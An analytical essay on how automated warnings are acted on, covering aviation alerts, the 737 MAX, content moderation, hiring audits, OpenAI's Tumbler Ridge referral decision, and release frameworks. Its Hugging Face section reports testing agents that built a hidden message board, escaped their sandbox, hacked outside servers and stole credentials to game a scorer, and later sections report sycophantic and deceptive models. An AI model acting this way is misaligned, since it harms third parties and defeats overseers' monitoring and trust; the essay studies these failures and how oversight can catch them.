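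Comparing planes that had the device with planes that didn't can mislead. A Dutch study published by the Flight Safety Foundation examined 156 crashes into terrain from 1988 to 1994 and found that 75 percent of the planes lacked a warning system. If such planes made 20 percent of all flights, they crashed 12 times as often per flight as the others. But they were more likely to be small planes flying to remote airports with poor radar, so they might have crashed more often even with the device. A researcher could make a better comparison using the gap between FAA mandates, which required the device on small commercial jets with ten or more seats from 1978 but on comparable turboprops only from 1992. If the crash rate fell for the jets but not for the turboprops between those years, the device would be the most likely reason.

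### Pilots who don't pull up

Business aviation now has much the same technology as the airlines but a worse safety record. NBAA (2026) credits the warnings with a 98 percent reduction in airline crashes into terrain over two decades, yet counts 38 jets and turboprops in accidents that killed 114 people from 2017 to 2025. Some of these planes may have been too small for the mandate to cover. But the head of NBAA's working group on the problem said pilots' response rates to the alerts are "generally quite poor," day and night, over both mountains and flat land. He suspects that crews think they have more time than they do, or don't believe the warning. Some alerts are false or unnecessary, such as those pilots have reported on a visual approach to an airport near Las Vegas.

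This result is surprising because pilots' lives depend on the warning, and it suggests that a strong incentive isn't enough if false alarms have led people to doubt the tool. NBAA's remedies are partly institutional. It has written practice scenarios for flight simulators and is surveying pilots about why they hesitate. A working paper published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, likewise says that technology and a good safety culture don't prevent these crashes unless crews are well trained and respond immediately.

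Pilots sometimes also need a rule for what to do when an automated warning about nearby traffic conflicts with a controller's instructions. Kroll and colleagues mention a midair collision that raised the question of whether pilots must follow the warning or may let the controller overrule it. A warning can make matters worse if one crew follows it and the other follows the controller.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

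The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they made it less stable in some critical situations. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which could push the nose down without waiting for the pilot. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could force the plane into a dive.

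This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, which crashed off Indonesia after the pilots had counteracted MCAS more than 20 times, and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which crashed six minutes after takeoff. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces much of what went wrong to Boeing's commercial goal of letting pilots of earlier 737s fly the MAX without training in a simulator. Boeing's chief engineer on the project told investigators that this was a "design objective." In 2011 Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots couldn't switch freely between the MAX and the earlier model. The FAA eventually approved a computer course that took about two hours as the required training.

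The goal also affected the plane's design. According to the committee, Boeing left out a backup airspeed indicator partly because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and he called the result "catastrophic." Boeing didn't tell the FAA this. It kept assuming that airline pilots would recognize the problem quickly, even though it didn't think they needed to know that MCAS existed.

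The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and some of its language is harsh, but it draws on Boeing's internal emails and on interviews with the people in charge. Prosecutors reached similar conclusions. In a 2021 agreement with Boeing, the Department of Justice described how two of the company's technical pilots deceived the FAA group that evaluates pilot training. In a later document, the department said that Boeing fraudulently obtained a training decision based on incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022, so it is less clear who was personally to blame than that the FAA lacked information about MCAS.

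MCAS detected a supposed danger and responded automatically. The pilots still had to interpret what was happening, and Boeing had given them the least help with that. The same plane had the same fault the day before the Lion Air crash. A third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit recognized what was going on, and the crew saved the plane by cutting electrical power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The captain left this out of the maintenance log, so the next crew didn't learn of it.

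The plane was also supposed to have an alert for disagreement between its two sensors. On most of the fleet it didn't work, because Boeing had mistakenly linked it to an optional indicator that many airlines hadn't bought. Several Boeing employees knew this, but Boeing kept delivering planes without telling airlines, pilots or the FAA. Boeing and the FAA don't consider the alert critical to safety, but the committee thinks it could have pointed the earlier crew, and then mechanics, to the faulty sensor.

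Boeing still had good reason to use flight-control software. Airbus reports that the rate of loss-of-control crashes is 91 percent lower on planes with the newest flight-control computers than on the generation before. A better version of MCAS would also have helped, and Boeing later changed the system to compare readings from both sensors. But Boeing had promised its customers that pilots wouldn't need simulator training, which gave it a reason not to look hard for evidence that they did. In January 2020 it reversed itself and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. Because the software and the training changed together, the MAX's later safety record can't show how much each change contributed.

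### YouTube's automated removals

Websites that remove harmful posts make far more decisions than airlines do, and their mistakes are usually easier to reverse. YouTube's software had long flagged videos for employees and contractors to review. In March 2020, when the pandemic kept many reviewers out of their offices, YouTube let the software remove more videos on its own.

YouTube's transparency reports show that the company removed about 11.4 million videos from April to June 2020, up from about 6.1 million in the previous quarter. Appeals rose from about 166,000 to 325,000. YouTube reinstated about half of the appealed videos, or roughly 160,000, up from one in four in the previous quarter. The company had expected this and said it had chosen to remove too much rather than too little, especially in areas such as child safety and violent extremism. It also generally stopped giving uploaders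 strikes, which can lead to the loss of a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. By September it was bringing reviewers back.

The software covered every step from detection to removal, but it couldn't reliably interpret a video, for example by telling extremist propaganda from a news report about it. YouTube partly made up for this by changing its penalties and letting people appeal, so it had adapted its institutions to a less accurate process.

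It is hard to tell from the figures how accurate the software was. Uploaders appealed fewer than 3 percent of the removals. Mistakes made up 1.4 percent of all removals if the rest were correct, but about half if the rest were wrong as often as the appealed ones. YouTube also changed its threshold for removal when it lost reviewers, and people were uploading different videos during the pandemic. To separate these causes, YouTube could have sent a random sample of removed videos to reviewers who didn't know what the software had decided.

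Large platforms have since shown how much depends on the threshold. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that one or two of every ten of its removals might be mistakes. It decided to scan automatically only for illegal content and the most serious violations, and to rely on users' reports for lesser ones. A few months later it reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half, while bullying and harassment on Facebook had risen slightly. Meta reduced false positives without needing a better classifier, by accepting more of the harm that its old settings would have caught.

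### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain hiring software for bias every year and to publish a summary. The main measure is the ratio between the rates at which the software recommends applicants from different groups. If it recommends 30 percent of female applicants and 40 percent of male applicants, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using software with a low one as long as it publishes the result and notifies applicants, though other laws still forbid discrimination.

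Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. If an employer posts no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or uses no such software.

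An employer also has little to gain from publishing. A bad ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500. Employers were also unlikely to be fined. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency in charge had received only two complaints in about two years. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32.

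The audit is a simple calculation, but a more sophisticated one would have made little difference, because the law let employers decide whether they needed an audit and the agency rarely questioned their decisions. The city could require every large employer to declare whether it uses hiring software. Failing to declare would then be a violation that anyone could see. Even full compliance wouldn't show that hiring had become fairer. To find that out, researchers would have to compare hiring before and after employers saw their ratios, preferably using employers in a similar city without such a law as a comparison group.

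### Finding flaws and fixing them

Software security has a similar gap between finding a problem and fixing it, but the main obstacle there is the amount of work rather than reluctance. AI models have become very good at finding flaws that attackers could use to break into systems. Someone must then confirm that each flaw is real, write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it. Much of the world's software depends on free components that a few volunteers maintain.

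Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI has found in other people's software. In 2026 Infosecurity Magazine described a critical review of this ledger by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the total.

That count was taken at a single point in time, and a fast-growing list will always contain many recent reports that nobody has had time to address. Maintainers may also have started with the most dangerous flaws, in which case the 217 repairs would matter more than their share of the total suggests. Maintainers are probably better off knowing about a flaw even before they fix it, provided that attackers don't learn of it first. But attackers can use AI to search the same software, so a long delay in fixing flaws is dangerous.

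Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI model reports 20 real flaws a week to a project whose volunteers can fix five. After a year, 780 are waiting. A model that finds flaws twice as fast would increase the backlog to 1,820 without increasing the number of repairs. If the original model also drafted repairs that let the volunteers work twice as fast, the backlog would be 520, and they would have fixed 520 flaws instead of 260. Paying for a second team of the same size would have the same effect. In either case, the volunteers would still have to trust the reports, and many false ones would use up the time they need for repairs.

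The ledger can't show whether drafted repairs or money for maintainers works better, because projects differ in how many flaws they have and how many people maintain them. Anthropic or another company could find out by offering some projects drafted repairs, others money, and others both, and then measuring how long serious flaws stay open.

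## Two cases in which warnings were raised and not acted on

Detailed case reports sometimes record how people argued over an alert before deciding what to do about it, which trials and crash statistics seldom do. In 2026 OpenAI had to account for two cases in which its employees had received a warning, looked into it and settled on a limited response. After the first, a ChatGPT user killed eight people in a small Canadian town. After the second, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

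These cases, like those studied in accident inquiries, became public only because of what happened afterward, so they are poor evidence of how often companies fail to act on a good warning. But they can show where a response failed, and they show that companies do not always act when their software finds a danger.

### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had written to ChatGPT about scenarios of gun violence, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in the Lethbridge Herald (2026). The account then went to human reviewers, according to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O’Leary, 2026). The reviewers had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer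 her to the police.

OpenAI concluded that she had broken the rules and banned the account. Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* reports that employees debated whether to contact the police, and that some thought real violence was possible and urged the company to alert the Canadian authorities. At the time, OpenAI referred users only if they posed an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, NDTV reports. The company's leaders judged that the conversations didn't meet this standard because they saw no credible and imminent planning, and OpenAI didn't contact the police.

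British Columbia's government, which is suing OpenAI, gives a harsher account. It alleges that the review team recommended a referral and that OpenAI's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested this claim. If it is true, the leaders overruled the people whose job was to judge such cases. But if only some reviewers favored a referral, the leaders may have been settling a disagreement.

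Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second account. OpenAI had software for detecting banned users who return, but it missed her, and the company discovered the second account only after her name became public.

On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. BC Coroners Service's *Chief coroner’s statement on Tumbler Ridge* (2026) confirms that she killed two adults and six children, so nine people died, including her. Police said about 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

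The software had detected the danger eight months earlier, and the warning had reached people with the authority to act. The response failed when they checked the conversations against a rule that required signs of a definite plan. A more accurate classifier would probably not have changed that decision, because nobody seems to have doubted that the account deserved attention.

Technical safeguards may have failed elsewhere, though. Better software might have caught the second account. The magazine Mother Jones reported this fall that ChatGPT had given Van Rootselaar advice on getting around its safeguards and on improving an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. Its article about the device relied on unnamed sources. If the reports are accurate, a model that refused to help might have done some good whatever OpenAI's leaders decided about contacting the police.

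British Columbia's lawsuit argues that one phone call to the police could have prevented the shooting. That is possible, since officers would have had eight months to visit the shooter and find out whether she had access to a gun, but they might have found no grounds to act. In May 2026 the authorities were still investigating her mental health care and her access to weapons at home, either of which may have mattered more than anything OpenAI did.

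### The case for a high threshold

*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) defends caution about calling the police. Geist argues that if the standard for reporting is too low, people who have done nothing wrong could face police investigations "or worse," and companies would have a reason to watch their users' private writing more closely. He expects the same standard to spread from chatbots to emails, text messages and stored documents, and so to almost everything people write.

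Very few people who write about violence go on to commit it, so a low threshold would produce mostly false reports, which can do harm. According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, one reason for restraint was that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. Edelson is a law firm that sues OpenAI, so it had no motive to invent a defense for the company. People might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts if they expected the police to visit, and the chatbot could then no longer direct them to help.

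Geist thinks that OpenAI should be judged on its process and whether it followed that process, because reporting the account looks like a better choice in hindsight than it did in June 2025. Psychologists have good evidence for this kind of hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told the outcome thought it had been more likely than people who weren't told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

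The same bias affects OpenAI's statement, in O'Leary's letter, that it would refer the account to the police if it discovered it today. A rule that catches one known killer is easy to write, but it is harder to know how many other accounts the rule would refer and how many of their owners are harmless. OpenAI could find out by giving reviewers several hundred old cases, including this one, with the names and outcomes removed. The old threshold was probably too high if the reviewers referred Van Rootselaar and three others, but it would be much easier to defend if they referred her and 200 others.

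However, following a process is a weak defense if the process is bad, and OpenAI had written its own threshold. Giansante points out that the law requires banks to report transactions linked to money laundering, and that health professionals have a duty to report when a patient poses a serious threat. In May 2026, AI companies in Canada had no comparable duty. She argues that companies that set their own thresholds, and face no consequences for getting them wrong, will tend not to act.

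The factory manager who ignored her smoke alarm had a similar incentive. A company that reports its customers to the police may lose some of them, while most of the harm from a missed warning falls on strangers. But if a law punished only missed warnings, companies would protect themselves by reporting nearly everything, as banks often do with doubtful transactions, and the police would have to find the few serious cases among the rest.

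A referral also doesn't have to mean a police visit. Canada's AI minister and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide which ones the police should see. This would change who interprets a warning without lowering the threshold for a police visit, but more people would see private conversations. Geist's own remedy is to require companies to publish their standards for escalation and an annual total of their reports to the police.

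### New referral rules, lawsuits and an inquest

OpenAI told the police about the account after the shooting, and the public learned of it on February 20. Four days later the AI minister, Evan Solomon, and three other ministers questioned the company's representatives in Ottawa. Solomon said afterward that OpenAI hadn't presented "substantial new safety protocols," and the justice minister warned that the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI didn't make changes.

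In a letter on February 26, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may not mention the target, the means and the timing. Experts in mental health and behavior now help with difficult cases. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. Most of these changes are to rules and staffing, and only the detection of returning users depends mainly on better software.

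The letter dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago." OpenAI didn't answer repeated questions about exactly when the changes took effect, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. The date matters because, if the criteria changed before February 10, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, and it says it would have referred this one under them. Software could have listed the old cases, but someone would have had to think to ask for the list.

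Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI hadn't alerted the police. Victims and their families filed lawsuits in California, where the company is based. In early September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to withdraw from mediation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026). The province filed its own suit later that month.

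OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims. According to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia because they concern local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and because the witnesses and records are there. The province replies that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report.

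The company also fought to keep the conversations secret. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on December 3 a federal judge ordered most of them to be released on December 8. Conversations about weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now. The judge wrote that ChatGPT's answers to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the lawsuits, so a trial would examine the product as well as the decision about the police.

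British Columbia's chief coroner has also ordered an inquest, in which a jury will hear evidence in public and recommend ways to prevent similar deaths. The inquest will consider the part AI played, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. An inquest doesn't assign blame, which may make it easier for witnesses to explain how they reached a decision. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its records, but it also gives everyone involved a reason to defend what they did.

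### Three warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The second case began inside OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI tests how well its models can hack, partly to decide which safeguards they need before release. One of its tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an AI agent must find and exploit a software flaw. The agents work in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to be isolated from the internet, and OpenAI turns off some safeguards to measure a model's full ability.

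In May 2026, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. The notes grew into a message board that nobody had authorized, and by May 26 some agents had used the same store to reach the internet. The first warning came around that time, when an internal team noticed an agent using the board and agents accessing the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

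The second came on June 27, when a security tool detected an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. They also found that the agents were using the software store as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but the reason may have been innocent. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so whoever gave the advice may have assumed that signs of hacking were part of the test.

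Late on July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the software store and it stopped working. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone had used administrator privileges to take over the store. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws they had found and reported a vulnerability to the software's maker. But OpenAI says that the leaders of incident response didn't know about the message board or understand why communication among the agents mattered. They repaired the store without asking why the agents had attacked it, and hacking tests resumed on July 7.

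Employees had seen the message board in May and again in June, but the people who led the response in July didn't know it existed. OpenAI has since promised to clarify which teams must respond to such incidents and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, which suggests this wasn't clear before.

### The breach and its discovery

On July 8 the agents reached the internet again and built a new message board. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that METR and Redwood Research, which examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 that took part in the attack. The agents could already produce the answers to their tasks.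 They were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that it would accept their answers as honestly found.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer, unaware that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and disclosed it publicly on July 21.

The discovery began with another security alert, at 12:03 UTC on July 19. By 14:43 agents had read 956 passwords and other secrets stored in OpenAI's own cloud systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. Even when staff took an alert seriously, agents worked so fast that they could do a lot of damage before anyone stopped them.

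### Whether more monitoring would have prevented it

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' chains of thought in many training runs and in most of the coding agents its employees use, but it didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had a good reason to turn off some safeguards during a hacking test, because a filter that blocks hacking also hides how well a model can hack. A monitor that only alerts staff wouldn't have hidden this.

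The finding makes a strong case for wider monitoring, but OpenAI reached it after the fact. For its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognize the kinds of behavior seen in this incident. If the current system includes those improvements, it has an unfair advantage on this test. OpenAI also doesn't report how many false pages the system would have sent over the same weeks, and a team that gets many false pages may respond more slowly to real ones.

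A page to on-call staff on July 10, the day before the breach, would also have been the latest of several warnings. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and the message board was first seen more than six weeks before. Employees had plenty of time to act on either. Under the same rules, the same on-call staff might have let the test continue again.

A chain-of-thought monitor might still have changed their minds, because its alerts are easier to interpret. A network scan during a hacking test can have several explanations, but an agent that was attacking Hugging Face wrote in its reasoning that its actions were "arguably unauthorized," which is much harder to explain innocently. Pilots benefited similarly when terrain warnings began to include the type of danger as well as the instruction to pull up.

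The models were another cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents were also more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. These technical fixes could prevent a similar incident even if the people on call made the same mistake again.

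### Tools and rules in OpenAI's response

OpenAI published its plans on August 26. They combine new tools with new rules, and the table lists the main ones by the step each is meant to improve.

| Step | What went wrong | New tools | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Chain-of-thought monitors didn't run on these tests | Wider monitoring and more sensors on research computers | Monitoring is compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests |
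| Interpret | Leaders didn't learn of the message board or see why it mattered | Automatic pages to researchers and security engineers | Severity levels set in advance, and a list of teams that must respond |
| Decide | On-call staff let the test continue | Planned: software that ends a test if nobody answers a page, and later fully automatic shutdown in severe cases | Staff pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false; clear authority to stop or restart a run |
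| Act | Responders took over five hours to begin stopping runs on July 19 | In development: a way to halt all tests of one type at once | Staff who receive a page may end the experiment |

The 30-minute rule could matter most because it reverses the burden of proof. On June 27, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the activity unless staff can rule the alert out. The June responders couldn't have done that, because they had already confirmed that the agents were misusing the software store.

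The rule would also have helped on July 19. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, who then have another 30 minutes to clear the alert. An alert at 12:03 would have led to a pause by about 13:00, well before the agents read the stored secrets.

This assumes that the alert counts as severe. Nobody seems to have thought it was in June, so whether the rule works will probably depend on how severity is defined. OpenAI says that unauthorized coordination between agents and attempts to get around restrictions may become triggers for escalation, and either trigger would have covered the June alert.

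A strict rule like this also depends on an accurate monitor. Suppose staff get ten severe alerts a week, nine of them false, and can clear two-thirds of the false ones in time to avoid a pause (these numbers are invented). They will pause three tests a week needlessly, and researchers will soon ask for exceptions. If a better monitor cuts the false alerts from nine to three, staff will pause only one test needlessly. With fewer needless pauses, the rule that makes staff act on alerts is more likely to last.

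OpenAI says responders are "expected" to pause tests, but they work for the company whose tests they would be interrupting. Automatic shutdown would take that decision away from them and be much faster, which will matter more as agents improve. But someone would still have to set the shutdown threshold and resist pressure to raise it after a few expensive false alarms.

### Critics of the response

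Some critics think the larger problem is how fast companies are developing these systems, which better safeguards don't address. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* calls OpenAI's changes the least the company can do and urges readers to take calls for a slowdown seriously. In July, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies had asked the US government to plan for a coordinated slowdown. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said after the investigation that no lab had a robust solution and that everyone needed more time. Platformer's writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

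More time would help researchers who are trying to make agents behave, but it's less clear that it would have prevented this breach, since OpenAI had six weeks after the first sighting of the message board and didn't use them. Still, a company that isn't racing to finish its tests may be more willing to stop one. After the breach, OpenAI paused some training and said in August that its largest planned run was still on hold, at significant cost. Slowing down was a much bigger institutional change than the 30-minute rule, but OpenAI did it voluntarily and can reverse it.

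In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) draws the opposite lesson and thinks the industry has invested far too little in tools for monitoring AI. His evidence also shows how hard it is to build them. METR's team had far too many records to read in the six days it spent at OpenAI, so it used AI models to analyze them. Some of those models began to adopt the attackers' point of view. One suggested that a colleague had been too critical of an agent that used stolen credentials, partly because the agent had "approval from the board," which was the agents' own message board.

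Outsiders know much less about the staff decisions behind the incident. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, so they didn't investigate why staff let the test continue in June or why the sighting in May went no further. OpenAI's own report is the main source on both, and the company says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs. Platformer notes that OpenAI wasn't legally required to publish so much detail.

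Government investigators may learn more. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, so investigators could compare how the three companies responded to similar warnings.

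## Eval suites and the decision to release a model

The staff who let OpenAI's hacking test continue in June 2026 had to interpret an ambiguous alert at short notice. A company deciding whether to release a model usually has far more test results, more time to study them and a safety framework it wrote in advance, but it also has much more money at stake.

### From a score to a decision

Most safety frameworks follow the same basic sequence. Suppose a company worries that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It decides what score on a set of laboratory problems would be cause for concern, then tests the model on them. If the model scores above that threshold, the company must add safeguards, such as a classifier that blocks questions about dangerous viruses. Someone then judges whether the safeguards are good enough and can refuse the release if they aren't.

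OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and recommends which safeguards to require. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so the group can't stop a release by itself. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

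Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. The company runs early-warning tests meant to set off an alert before a model reaches one, and internal councils then review the plan for dealing with the danger. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. All three companies kept the final decision in-house.

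The law has begun to give these documents some force. OpenAI wrote a second one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California and European Union rules. It covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the framework it published. That is a small sum for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public in November, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why.

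### Where judgment enters

A company can't ethically test whether a model helps amateurs make weapons by having amateurs try to make them, so the tests measure what OpenAI calls proxies, such as how well the model solves related problems. A low score can help rule out a danger, but a high score doesn't prove that the danger is real. OpenAI follows up with expert testers and sometimes with expensive outside evaluations, then makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence."

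That judgment can make a company more careful than a rule based only on test scores would. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but couldn't rule it out. It also treats the result of a one-time test as a minimum for what a model can do, because people may later find ways to get more out of the model.

But an executive who wants to release a model can use the same freedom to decide that a bad result came from a faulty test, or that the remaining risk is acceptable. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the next month. Under its own framework, it must have concluded by then either that the model was below the threshold or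 that its safeguards were sufficient, and both conclusions require judgment as well as a score.

OpenAI says it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that justification fail. An outside auditor could review several years of these documents and count the mistakes. A company with unbiased judgment should have overestimated its models' danger about as often as it underestimated it, or more often if it builds in a margin of safety. If nearly all the mistakes favored release, the company probably needs stricter rules or a different person to make the decision.

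### Exceptions for competition

The frameworks also let developers change their commitments if rivals don't follow similar rules. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones.

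Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its 2023 promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, as TIME reported. Under the new policy, it promised to delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant. The company reasoned that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development.

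This reasoning is fairly strong for misuse. If a rival already sells a model that will explain how to make a nerve agent, a second such model adds less danger than the first, because an attacker can already use the rival's. The reasoning is much weaker for the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. A rival's badly behaved model doesn't make a developer's own model any less likely to misbehave, so two such models are roughly twice as dangerous as one. A framework could allow for this by limiting the exception to misuse.

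The company that wants the exception also decides whether its rival's safeguards are comparable. If every developer has such a clause, they could all loosen their rules after one of them lapses, or is mistakenly believed to have lapsed. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment helps, because it gives the rival a chance to object.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people excessively. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published an unusually frank post-mortem a week later.

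Automated tests of the update had looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' misgivings, and later said this was the wrong decision.

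By Sunday, two days after the launch, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

Better statistics couldn't have made the A/B test a good safeguard. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it believes this weakened another signal that had limited flattery. People often like flattery, and a model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test that measures approval, however bad its advice is. OpenAI therefore needed a test that didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

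The safety framework didn't help either, since flattery wasn't among the dangers it tracked. It was written to address mass casualties and enormous economic losses, while a flattering model does its harm across many separate conversations. OpenAI responded by adding tests for flattery and a rule that problems with a model's behavior could block a launch even when the evidence was qualitative. The tests might have been enough by themselves, because a bad score is harder to dismiss than testers' misgivings. The rule is more useful for problems nobody has thought to test for. It could also cause needless delays if expert testers often have similar misgivings about harmless updates.

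### GPT-6.1 Astra and the Preparedness team

Seventeen months later, OpenAI made the opposite choice. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, and reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back with them. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Both faults are more serious when a model works this way, because nobody is watching each step.

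OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on one task for a long time, which the company had given to a limited number of its own staff. The model failed in ways the existing tests hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. This is a sensible way to improve a test suite, but it relies on a company noticing the failures while they are still minor.

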